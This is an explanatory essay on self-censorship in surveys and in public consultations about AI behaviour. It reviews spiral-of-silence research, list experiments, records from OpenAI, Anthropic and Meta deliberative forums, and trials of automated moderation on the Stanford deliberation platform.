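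Some people hold back more than others in any company. Hayes, Glynn and Shanahan developed a scale for this trait in 2005, according to Heterodox Academy, an association that promotes open debate in universities. Questioning the same people repeatedly helps because a shy person is shy in all three interviews, so shyness alone cannot produce a change between them. The order of events is less certain, because people who start to speak more may hear more agreement as a result and then decide that opinion is moving their way.

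Thurre and colleagues looked at what people had done instead of what they said they would do. They used surveys of 195,194 people in 15 European countries between 2002 and 2016. They counted people as outspoken if they had signed a petition, worn a campaign badge or joined a demonstration in the past year, and compared supporters with opponents on two issues, immigration and the European Union.

Supporters of immigration were more outspoken than opponents in all 15 countries. Over time, however, they lost ground in France, Ireland and Switzerland and gained ground in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom.

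Thurre and colleagues treat all seven changes as spirals of silence, but not all of them meet their own definition, which requires one side to speak less while the other speaks more. In France and Switzerland, supporters became quieter but opponents did not become significantly more outspoken. In Ireland, the only significant change was that strong opponents spoke more. Only two of the 30 combinations of country and issue showed both parts of the pattern. These were in Germany, where supporters of immigration became more outspoken and supporters of the EU became less outspoken.

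The measure is also imprecise, because the surveys did not record what the petitions and demonstrations were about. An opponent of immigration who signed a petition to save a hospital would count as outspoken. Thurre and colleagues also had no data on what people believed about public opinion, so they could not check whether the people who went quiet felt outnumbered. Their study and Matthes's panel make it plausible that spirals sometimes occur, but do not show that spirals are common.

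### In person and online

Early enthusiasts for social media hoped it would give people with minority views somewhere to speak. *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (Hampton, Rainie and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a Pew Research Center survey of 1,801 American adults in 2013. That summer Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone and email records. The public was divided, with 49% saying the leak served the public interest and 44% saying it did harm.

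The best-known result is that 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the subject in person, while only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 86% includes anyone willing to talk in at least one of four settings. The gap is smaller but still large for individual settings, with 75% willing to talk at a family dinner, 68% at a community meeting and 66% at work, compared with 43% of Facebook users willing to discuss the subject on Facebook.

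Of the people who were unwilling to discuss the subject in person, only 0.3% would have posted about it on social media. The topic may have lowered this figure, since some people may have hesitated to criticise online surveillance online. Still, the result suggests that moving a consultation online may not be enough to get shy participants to speak up. People on Facebook usually post under their own names, and friends and employers can find the posts years later, so the result may not apply to platforms that hide names.

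People were more willing to talk if they thought their listeners agreed with them. Hampton and colleagues report that people who thought their co-workers agreed with them had 2.92 times the odds of joining a conversation at work. If half of the other employees would join in, about 74% of those with like-minded co-workers would. The same calculation gives 66% for family dinners and for Facebook, and 59% for a restaurant with close friends. Agreement therefore made the least difference among friends, although the 2018 meta-analysis found its strongest effect among people close to the speaker. The issue surveyed may explain the difference, because few Americans had personally felt the effects of the surveillance programme.

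About 74% of people also said their close friends agreed with them about the leaks, and 15% said their friends disagreed, even though the country was almost evenly split. Part of the reason is wishful thinking, and part is that people choose friends who think as they do. People on a randomly selected panel may therefore encounter more disagreement than they are used to. They will also know less about where the others stand, since 37% of respondents could not say whether even their own neighbours agreed with them.

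### Feeling less free to speak

In other surveys, researchers ask people directly whether they hold back. In 1954, at the height of the American campaign against suspected communists, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked people whether they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to, and 13% said they did not. In *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, Gibson and Sutherland repeated the question in 2020 and found that 46% did not. They link the rise to affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people on the other political side.

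One weakness of the question is that it asks people to compare the present with their own past. Someone who has never felt free can truthfully say she feels as free as ever. A once outspoken person can also answer no after becoming only slightly more careful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, a post on a legal blog, adds that people will interpret a vague phrase like "free to speak your mind" differently.

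German surveys avoid the comparison with the past and show a similar trend. *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson, 2025) reports that 83% of West Germans felt they could express their political opinions freely in 1971, but only 45% of Germans did in 2021. It also compares American surveys from 1987 and 2022 that asked about five settings, such as work and the family. The share of people who felt able to speak freely in all five fell from 72% to 23.5%. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the later survey counted anyone who was even slightly worried as not feeling free to speak, and its questions were slightly different.

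More recent surveys suggest that the fear has eased. The Freedom Forum, a foundation that promotes free expression, found that 71% of Americans were afraid to speak freely in 2024 and 65% in 2025 (*Where America Stands*, 2025). By September 2026 the figure had fallen to 60% (Buchanan, *Freedom Forum*, 2026). In a May 2026 poll described in The Steady State's *Afraid to Speak, Afraid for Democracy*, 54% said that worry about the consequences made them hesitate to express political views.

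The results depend heavily on the question. FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026), a survey by an American free-speech group, asked people in January how often they had watched what they said during the past month. 20% said never, 28% once or twice, 32% a handful of times, 12% a couple of times a week and 8% nearly every day. A writer could therefore report self-censorship at 80%, 52% or 20%, depending on which answers they counted. Many people would consider holding back once or twice a month ordinary tact.

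Self-censorship in these surveys also varies by education and race. Education is a form of status, yet people with more of it report more self-censorship. Persuasion's *Americans Are Self-Censoring at Record Rates* puts the rate at 27% for Americans who did not finish high school, 34% for those who did and 45% for those with several years of college. Gibson found that in 1987 black Americans were more afraid than white Americans to express their views to co-workers (23.1% and 12.8%), but by 2022 white Americans were more worried (57.3% and 43.9%).

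This is compatible with the evidence that educated people talk more in Deliberative Polls and in hypothetical train conversations, because the surveys ask whether people feel free to speak, not how much they talk. Someone who talks a lot also has more chances to hold back an opinion. Gibson suggests that educated people are also more aware of what others consider acceptable. In the group discussing romantic chatbots, the lecturer might do most of the talking while keeping his real opinion to himself. Organisers who look for self-censorship only among quiet or less-educated participants would overlook his.

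### Estimating what people won't admit

People who hide their views may also hide them from a survey interviewer. A list experiment is a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any one person revealing it.

Suppose organisers want to know how many people think chatbots should be allowed to act as romantic partners. They randomly divide 1,000 people into two halves. Each person in the first half sees three harmless statements, such as "I prefer short answers to long ones", and reports only how many they agree with. The second half does the same with a list that also includes the statement about romantic partners. The two halves should be alike apart from the extra statement, so if the average is 1.6 in the first half and 2.0 in the second, about 40% of people agree with it (2.0 − 1.6).

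The companion user can answer "two" without anyone knowing which two statements she means. If she agrees with everything on the list, her answer reveals that, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that few people would accept all of. They also have to assume that people count honestly and that the extra statement does not change how people react to the others.

If 500 other people answered the question openly and only 25% agreed, the organisers could estimate that 15% of the population held the view but concealed it. That estimate is very uncertain because people's counts vary for reasons unrelated to romance. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the 40% has a margin of error of 12 points. The margin for the 15-point gap is about 13, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points.

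Researchers have used list experiments where honesty could be far more dangerous than on a citizen panel. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) estimated from list experiments in early 2015 that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared list experiments with direct questions across many subjects and found that the difference was typically under ten points, and close to zero in some areas.

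A typical gap is therefore smaller than the example's margin of error, which is a good reason to doubt a single dramatic result. A pollster who runs list experiments on many topics and divides the answers by age and party will find some wide gaps by chance, and people remember those.

The sponsors' framing adds to the problem. Populace, an American think tank, uses list experiments to compare public and private opinion. FIRE's *Commitment to democracy doesn’t end at the ballot box* presents a Populace survey as evidence that Americans agree about a lot but are "afraid to say it". In that survey, 58% felt unable to speak honestly on controversial topics, and 61% said they censored themselves for fear of offending others. But someone who doesn't want to offend a colleague may be kind rather than frightened. Groups that campaign for free speech have an interest in the more alarming reading.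 Their figures may still be right, but the wording is worth checking before quoting them.

### Other reasons for silence

People also keep quiet because they have nothing to say. Hampton and colleagues found that people were more willing to discuss the Snowden leaks if they were interested in the topic, felt strongly about it or thought they knew a lot about it. A consultation loses little when someone without an opinion stays silent. But indifference cannot explain all of this silence, because in Noelle-Neumann's surveys the losing side was quieter even among people interested in politics.

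Politeness is hard to separate from fear as a reason for staying silent. AEI's *Fear of Speaking Out Online* reports that 42% in the 2025 Freedom Forum survey cited fear of violence as a reason for not speaking freely, and 37% cited tension with family and friends. Violence is not a realistic danger in most moderated discussions, and panelists speak with strangers rather than family and friends, so national surveys probably overstate how much people would hold back in these discussions.

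The reliance on hypothetical questions is a fair complaint, since people may not know what they would do on a train. Thurre and colleagues suspect that these questions have made the effect look smaller than it is. But the 2018 meta-analysis found that differences in measurement did not noticeably change the result, so better questions might not reveal a much larger effect.

The link between expecting disagreement and keeping quiet holds despite these objections, at about the size that the meta-analysis gives. The rise in the number of people who say they feel less free also holds, although its exact size depends on the wording. Widespread self-censorship does not necessarily distort public opinion badly, because the balance of expressed views shifts only if one side holds back more than the other. Gibson makes a similar point, and in his 2022 survey Republicans and Democrats differed little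 in how reluctant they were to speak. An organiser therefore learns very little about a consultation from the fact that 60% of Americans are afraid to express themselves.

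## What the records of public input on AI behaviour show

AI companies and their partners have published records of their consultations with the public. These records are better evidence than national surveys, which can't show how much people hold back when a company asks them what its chatbot should do. The organisers set out to collect opinions, so most of the clues about self-censorship come from comparisons they made for other reasons.

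| Process | Participants | Who could see a contribution | What the organisers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI, June 2023 | 1,000 in the United States | Other participants could read the statements | Choices between pairs of statements |
| Anthropic with the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 in the United States | Other participants could read the statements | Votes on statements |
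| Meta on chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | The small group heard the discussion but did not see the questionnaires | Questionnaires before and after |
| Meta on AI agents, October 2024 | Nearly 900 in five countries | As above | As above |
| OpenAI's rankings, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | The researchers, and later anyone who downloaded the data | Rankings, ratings and written reasons |
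| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | As for Meta's forums | As for Meta's forums |
| Meta on AI glasses, November 2025 | 319 in the United States | As for Meta's forums | As for Meta's forums |

The published results described here don't include any estimate of self-censorship. Stanford's platform records how long each person speaks, but Chang and colleagues compare opinions, not speaking time, by gender, age and education in the 2023 results.

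### Reasons written for a company

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey worked alone, so no lecturer could sway them. OpenAI compared their rankings of four replies with those of a language model that ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of replies, guessing would have produced 50%. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

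People tend to be careful about what they say on these subjects, so private ranking may have picked up objections to OpenAI's rules that they would not have voiced in a group. For example, a participant who wants chatbots to write erotica can rank an erotic reply first. But some of the disagreement may have come from the comparison itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the choice of model affects the ranking.

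The written reasons are more exposed to self-censorship than the rankings, because a reason can reveal a person's motive as well as their preference, and in Loury's account people are judged on their motives. OpenAI let participants write in their native language, which should have helped those who would have sounded less educated in English. It lists eight limitations of the survey, but does not mention that people may have written something other than what they thought.

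*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes another part of the same survey. After ranking the replies, participants saw six criteria that a reply might meet. They rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own criteria, which no other participant saw. If the companion user wrote that a chatbot should never end a relationship without warning, no other participant would think less of her, but none could support her either.

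She would have found it easier if the researchers had already listed the point, because she would only have had to rate it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made criteria may anchor people's answers or miss concerns that matter to them. Self-censorship makes the second problem worse, since the concerns researchers overlook may also be the ones people are least willing to raise.

The researchers also used language models to filter the criteria that participants wrote, removing those that were irrelevant, unclear or too subjective to apply. About 15,000 criteria remained. In the full version of the data, each criterion that a reply meets adds to its score, before scaling, by

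contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

This formula gives fairly heavy weight to a single person's rating. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average adds 10 (5 × 2), the same as one that only its author rates, at 10.

A shorter version of the data keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. The full list includes a criterion that the chatbot should give the Islamic context and another that it should avoid religious commentary. The short list omits both but includes a criterion that the chatbot should mention gender equality. A developer who used only the short list would not know that participants had disagreed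 about religion.

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria predict which replies people prefer by asking 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the requests. The reply that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the result was similar among people who had not taken part in the original survey. Although the test was not designed to check whether people wrote their criteria mainly for show, such criteria should predict preferences poorly, so these criteria reflect real preferences to some extent. But someone who hides a view from the company when writing criteria can also hide it when ranking replies, so the two can agree even if the person was candid in neither.

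OpenAI's published data include each person's ranking and reasons, which would allow a closer check for self-censorship. If people's reasons contradicted their rankings more often on sexual or political requests than on others, that would suggest they were presenting their motives as more respectable than they were.

### What moderators take out

In statement voting, organisers can remove a view even after someone has dared to write it down. Huang and colleagues removed statements from Anthropic's 2023 exercise, including some that could not be implemented by changing the model's constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They preferred rewriting to deleting, so they expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users.

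The Collective Intelligence Project had used similar rules a few months earlier, when it asked Americans to complete a sentence about making AI safe for the public. Its report *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) says that moderators removed the statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because nobody could act on it, so participants never voted on it. The published ranking shows that people preferred regulation to leaving AI unchecked, but not how many would have preferred no AI.

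When a view is missing from the final ranking, readers can't tell from the ranking alone whether nobody held it, nobody dared to write it, or a moderator removed it. Organisers can show whether a moderator removed it by publishing the deleted submissions.

The same exercise suggests that organisers are poor at guessing what participants would say. Of the 136 statements that people ranked, the organisers had written 92 and participants 44, yet participants had written all of the top five. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330. The comparison is a little unfair, because the organisers wrote their statements to cover a wide range of risks, not to be popular. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that organisers could make up for self-censorship by writing the missing statements themselves.

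Six participants later discussed the findings with OpenAI at a round table, and the organisers published a transcript. One woman worried that people would become dependent on chatbots and added, "I see myself falling into that same trap." So at least one person was willing to admit something mildly embarrassing in front of OpenAI. But she was hardly typical, because the organisers chose the six from people who had volunteered to speak, after talking to each to check that they were serious.

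Anthropic's exercise produced an experimental model trained on the public's principles. Huang and colleagues found that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. It also tended to reframe contentious requests in a positive way where the other model refused. According to Anthropic, about half of the content of the two sets of principles overlapped. These results show that a developer can train a model on principles from the public, but no test compared those principles with what people privately wanted.

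### Who never arrives

The control group in Meta's 2023 forum gives a rough idea of how many people the discussion itself put off. Of the 1,502 people in that group, who only had to answer two questionnaires, 74% finished, compared with 39% of the 3,974 people invited to a weekend of video discussion. If the invited group had finished at the same rate as the control group, the forum would have had about 2,930 participants instead of 1,545.

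Many people have other plans for a weekend, so lack of time probably explains much of the loss. But some may have stayed away because they didn't want strangers to see or hear them. If their views differ from those of the people who came, the forum starts with an unrepresentative mix of opinions.

In Germany, the people who came to the discussion seem to have been less favourable than the control group from the start. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), they rated the proposal to allow any use of chatbots, including romantic relationships, at 3.77 before the discussion, while the control group initially rated it at 4.83. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants were also less favourable than the controls, by about 0.3 points in each country. Chance could explain any one of those three differences, but participants were less favourable in all four countries.

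Supporters of romantic chatbots may therefore have been less willing to join a video discussion, possibly out of embarrassment. Another possibility, at least in Germany, is that the participants were more cautious in general. They differed significantly from the control group on 13 of 36 proposals and were also warier, for instance, of letting chatbots use people's online activity, which is unrelated to romance.

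Very few participants came from the least educated group. Chang and colleagues report that Americans who had only finished primary school agreed less than others with almost every proposal, but they made up just 2.8% of the 393 American participants, or about 11 people. In Spain, where the report describes differences of 30 to 40 percentage points on one proposal, the group had about four people. Weighting can give their answers more influence, but it can't show how people with little schooling fare in a discussion with graduates.

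Repeated invitations may bring in more hesitant people, but those people might say less in the discussion. In *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone use data from the 2023 forum to compare how much people in each wave of recruitment spoke, interrupted and voted. A discussion can be unrepresentative even when the sample looks representative. For example, if three members of a group of ten needed repeated invitations and each speaks half as long as the others, they make up 30% of the group but do only 18% of the talking.

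### Men, women and romantic chatbots

Before the 2023 discussions, Spanish men were about 19 percentage points more likely than Spanish women to support letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Afterwards the gap was 12 points, because women had moved towards the men's position. In the United States, the gap stayed at about 20 points. In Brazil, the widest gap was over whether chatbots should be humanlike. Men's support rose from 59.9% to 62.7% and women's fell from 52.7% to 48.8%, so the gap grew from 7 points to 14.

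The change in Spain is consistent with status characteristics theory, but Spanish women may equally have been persuaded by good arguments that happened to favour the men's side. The final questionnaires would look the same either way. Ciesla, in *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling*, explains that the control group's purpose is to show that the event caused the changes in opinion. It can't separate the two explanations, because the women encountered both the arguments and the men at the event.

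Changes of seven points could also easily be due to chance. With about 200 men and 200 women in Spain, a gap between them has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and the margin in Brazil is slightly larger. Chang and colleagues note that in Spain the wide gaps mostly narrowed and the small gaps mostly grew. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern even if nobody had influenced anyone else.

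There is no sign in the three countries that women routinely deferred to men. Women moved towards men in one, away from them in another and hardly at all in the third. However, these few cases are among the largest gaps from 38 proposals, so they can't show what usually happened.

The forum's transcripts could help show whether participants deferred to a speaker or were persuaded by the argument. Some groups must have heard the same argument from a man and others from a woman. If women changed their minds more often after hearing it from a man, the speaker's status would be the likelier explanation, though men might also have put the argument differently.

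In October 2024, Meta held another forum, about AI agents, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Chang and colleagues again had a control group, this time of 1,033 people. Gender made no significant or consistent difference to how people rated the 19 proposals, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the project. If men and women agree, the totals depend less on whose views prevail. But women could have held the same opinions as men and still spoken half as much, leaving some of their reasons and experiences out of the discussion.

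In STELA, a project published in 2024, Google DeepMind held separate discussions of chatbot replies with four groups that have historically had little say in the United States. This meant participants did not have to explain themselves to other participants from groups with more standing. The project had no matching mixed groups for comparison, so it cannot show whether they spoke more freely as a result.

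### Forums on agents and AI glasses

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 asked people in the United States and India what AI agents should be allowed to do. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to the complex tasks if the agent had to get the user's final approval. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's culture instead of inferring it from location or language.

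Answers gathered separately from the forum were similar. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the sixth round of the Project's Global Dialogues, about eight in ten of more than 1,000 respondents around the world preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations. This is some reassurance that the forum's result did not depend on group pressure. However, the two exercises are not fully independent. The Project advised the forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, and gave it these findings. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* also doesn't explain how the Project recruited respondents or how private their answers were.

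Meta's forum on AI glasses, held the same month, shows more clearly whose opinions changed. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 Americans about glasses that would constantly monitor the wearer's surroundings and automatically determine when to record.

| Opinion of always-on glasses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% |
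| Don't know or no answer | 13.3% | 3.9% |

Opposition grew by 18 points, while support fell by only about two and the share of people with a neutral opinion or none fell by about 16. As with the German answers on romance in 2023, the simplest reading is that the discussion mostly led undecided people to make up their minds. Undecided people would also be the most likely to adopt the opinion of whoever sounds confident.

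Some participants pointed out that always-on glasses could help people with poor sight or hearing, who would otherwise have to keep granting permission. It would be useful to know whether any of these participants had a disability themselves. People who would benefit from the glasses have the strongest case for them but, like the companion user, may have to disclose something personal to make it.

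The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported that its associate director, Alice Siu, said more companies would join another Industry-Wide Forum in 2026. The lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, still listed past forums only from 2025.

### Admitting to using AI

People have reason to expect disapproval if they say they rely on AI. In 2025, Jessica Reif and colleagues at Duke University reported four experiments with more than 4,000 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did. In Anthropic's interviews with professionals the same year, 69% of those from the general workforce mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. One of them, a fact-checker, had said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI.

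People may hide their AI use from researchers too. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues found that university students were much more likely to say that their peers used AI than that they did themselves. Some students may have overestimated how much their peers used it, so the difference is not an exact measure of concealment.

Reluctance to admit using a chatbot affects consultations that compare users with non-users. In the United States, 59.5% of participants in Meta's 2023 forum said beforehand that they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, and 71.3% said so afterwards. Chang and colleagues attribute the rise to the deliberations, and some people surely did try a chatbot because of them. But others may have found it easier to admit to using one after a weekend with people who talked about it openly. If so, some of the "non-users" in the first questionnaire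 were users, and the two groups differed more than the results showed.

Companion chatbots probably carry more stigma than AI at work. In an online survey, Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular. Perhaps few people want AI to do these things, or perhaps few like to admit that they do. Meta's forums don't show which explanation is right. In 2023, approval of the statement that people will feel less lonely with chatbots rose after discussion in all four countries, but in 2024 a similar statement lost approval.

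The same survey suggests that people who depend on AI will usually be outnumbered by people who worry about dependence. It found that 56% of respondents feared AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of them said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. Most of the worried participants in a discussion of dependence would therefore be talking about other people. Overall, roughly a quarter of Americans depend on AI in this sense, and more than half of them are not worried about it.

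Heavy users may also have no allies in their discussion group. About 6% of Americans used AI every day for both work and personal life in late 2025. Someone in that 6% has a 57% chance of being the only one in a randomly chosen group of ten. Heavy users in America also face less favourable opinions of AI than they did in 2023. Before the discussions began, 49.8% of American participants in Meta's 2023 forum thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% in 2025.

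### The company as host

In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, participants were more positive about AI after the discussions than before, by 1.1 to 11.8 points. They may have learned something encouraging or enjoyed trying the tools. They may also have wanted to be polite to Meta, which organised the events and sells AI products. A control group would show whether opinion was improving everywhere at the time, but it could not distinguish learning from politeness, since its members were not Meta's guests.

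Other answers suggest that politeness had limits. After a weekend at Meta's forum on AI glasses, only 15.2% of participants thought companies should decide how people use the glasses in private, the same share as before. Opposition to letting companies decide how people use them in public rose slightly, from 58.7% to 63.2%. Support for letting companies decide on use at work and in schools grew from 23.0% to 34.1%, but participants much preferred to leave that to the workplace or school itself. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey.

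Sponsorship could also distort results by keeping critics away. The German participants in 2023 are evidence against this, since they were warier of AI than people who didn't take part. A company's influence over the questions is more certain. OpenAI chose which requests people would see. The forum on AI glasses offered three proposals about what the glasses should record, and none of them was a ban. Someone who objects to the whole product can answer every question honestly without conveying that objection.

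Most critics object that companies also decide what to do with the answers. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy by 2024. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore argues that these have led to little. She advised OpenAI on a programme that in 2023 chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of consulting the public, and she says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. She also complains that a small internal team wrote the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, even though Anthropic had already shown that the public could help to write one. The document supports her on authorship, since Askell and colleagues credit Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers.

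*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, goes further and objects to such documents even when they are good. It argues that the more thorough a company's constitution is, the more it seems to settle questions the public should still be debating. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, similarly complains that a handful of executives and officials make these decisions with no political accountability.

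The companies support public input in principle. Anthropic wrote alongside its survey results that AI's direction "should not be set only by the companies building it". Meta calls the Industry-Wide Forum a possible blueprint for further discussions across the industry. Neither company promises in these statements to adopt what the public asks for. Cohere, another of the forum's sponsors, said that the results underscored the importance of its existing priorities, but participants had asked for security and privacy, which are easy for a company to endorse.

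OpenAI gives the fullest defence of keeping the final say. Its participants judged one request at a time, so they did not have to weigh erotica against children's safety, for instance, or consider that a permissive rule might allow political manipulation on a huge scale. These are good reasons not to turn a survey directly into rules, but they also weaken participants' incentive to be frank. The companion user would risk embarrassment by explaining what her chatbot means to her, and the company might then set her answer aside without telling her why.

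Landemore nevertheless wants the companies to start a worldwide consultation through their own chatbots, because no government can reach so many people so quickly. Someone with an embarrassing habit would then be telling the company about it instead of a group of strangers. The company asking for the companion user's opinion might already hold a year of her conversations. She might worry about what it would do with a candid answer, or praise the product because she is afraid of losing it.

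Organisers could measure this kind of pressure quite cheaply by sending the same questionnaire to two random halves of a sample, one under the company's name and the other under a university's. If companion users were more critical of the product in the university's version, the difference would be a rough measure of how much the company's name made them hold back.

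## Trials of remedies: speaking queues, anonymity and AI mediators

Measuring self-censorship afterwards does not help the companion user to speak. Organisers have tried to make speaking easier by sharing out turns, hiding names, and having a language model collect or combine people's views. Researchers have tested most of these methods, but they have measured satisfaction and changes of opinion more often than who spoke and who held back.

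### A queue instead of a moderator

Meta's forums and the "Shaping Our Future" poll used the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which hosted more than 30,000 people between 2018 and 2025. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who built the platform, explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) how it runs a discussion without a human moderator. Participants' microphones stay off between their turns, and everyone can see the queue. After a 45-second turn, a speaker can rejoin the queue at the back. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock, but must then wait another 15 seconds before interrupting again.

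The software also prompts people who stay quiet. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a message encouraging them to speak. If one person says nothing for about three minutes, only that person gets the message, whereas a human moderator would have to call on her in front of the group. Some prompts are questions about whichever argument in the briefing the group has discussed least. These could let the companion user talk about loneliness without seeming to have raised it herself. The platform randomly skips some prompts so that its builders can estimate how well the prompts work.

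The software checks for abuse by giving each remark in its live transcript a toxicity score and looking for banned words. Participants can also report someone as abusive or off-topic. The rest of the room then votes on the complaint, and the result goes to a human supervisor, who can silence or remove the speaker. This vote puts unpopular views at risk. If most of the room finds romantic chatbots distasteful, the people whose reaction the companion user feared would be voting on whether her story is off-topic.

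The 45-second limit on each turn prevents long speeches, but it doesn't limit how much one person says in total. On the second day of "Shaping Our Future", one participant spoke for almost 27 minutes, equal to 35 full turns, while the average was four minutes. The builders had tried a weighted queue that was slightly fairer, but people preferred a queue they could follow.

Others said little even though there was time for them to say more. On the first day, the members of an average group spoke for a total of about 35 minutes in a 90-minute session, which is about half of the time left after subtracting 20 minutes for instructions and for writing questions to the experts. Some of those 35 minutes may also have been silent. Democracy Technologies noticed that many people in Meta's 2023 forum did not realise they could end a turn early, so everyone waited for the clock to run out.

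The software fills each room at random from the people who have arrived, so latecomers tend to end up together. If people with irregular working hours are late more often, some rooms will have too many of them and others too few.

The best comparison with human moderators comes from Finland. For *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues drew a sample of 30,000 Finns, of whom 671 took part, and randomly assigned them to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes in person with a moderator, on Zoom with a moderator, or on Stanford's automated platform. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings, for instance towards legalising cannabis, and that the setting made no significant difference to how people experienced the discussion.

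With about 224 people in each setting, the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Gelauff and colleagues report that a later trial in Nepal, which used sound without video, had mostly the same results as the Finnish one. These results are good news for organisers who can't afford moderators. They are less informative about status, because opinions can shift by the same amount in a group where everyone talks and in one where only three people do.

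Evidence on whether men and women participate equally is mixed. In a Japanese poll on the platform, its builders found preliminary signs that men and women participated more equally than they do in person. In "Shaping Our Future", which used the same kind of queue and prompts, men spoke considerably longer than women on both days.

### Online and face to face

In 2012, the American Institutes for Research ran a large randomised trial for a US government health agency. The topic was whether patients and doctors should be free to choose any treatment, regardless of the evidence for its effectiveness, or whether society should set limits. People in one of the five arms only read background material, and 961 others took part in one of four kinds of discussion.

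Researchers later measured how unequally people spoke, using the Gini index, which economists normally apply to incomes. It is 0 if everyone says the same amount and 1 if one person does all the talking. For a group of N people,

G = (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1) − 2 × Σ(PᵢXᵢ) ÷ [N(N − 1) × average X]

Here Xᵢ is the number of words that person i says, and Pᵢ is that person's rank, with 1 for the most talkative. In a group of four who speak in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, the index is 0.33. If the most talkative person says 50% more, making the proportions 6, 3, 2 and 1, the index rises to 0.44.

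| Type of discussion | Moderation | Gini index for words |
|---|---|---|
| One two-hour meeting in person | Active | 0.351 |
| Two meetings in person, with an online text forum in the week between | Active | 0.368 (meetings only) |
| Online Deliberative Poll by voice, four sessions of 75 minutes | Light, by students | 0.439 |
| Citizens' panel in person, two and a half days | Active, with three facilitators | 0.448 |

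The online poll was more unequal than the shorter meetings and about as unequal as the citizens' panel. Participants were randomly assigned, so differences between them probably don't explain these gaps. But the four formats also differed in length and moderation, not only in whether people met in person, so the trial can't isolate the effect of going online.

Women spoke about as much as men in every type of discussion except the single two-hour meeting. Race mattered more than gender. White participants spoke more than others in the online poll and black participants spoke less, and some of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. No gap remained in the in-person discussions after the same adjustment. The researchers suspect that the online moderators did too little to encourage people to speak.

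Women who posted in the text forum contributed as much as the men there, although the same women had said less than men in the meetings. But participation in the forum was more unequal overall. Among the people who used it, the inequality index was 0.467 for what they wrote and 0.345 for what they said in person. Forum users had also been the more talkative people in the meetings, so the forum mostly gave another outlet to people who were already speaking up.

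Black participants rated three of the four types of discussion as more equal than white participants did, even though they generally said less. Asking people whether a discussion was fair is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how long each person spoke.

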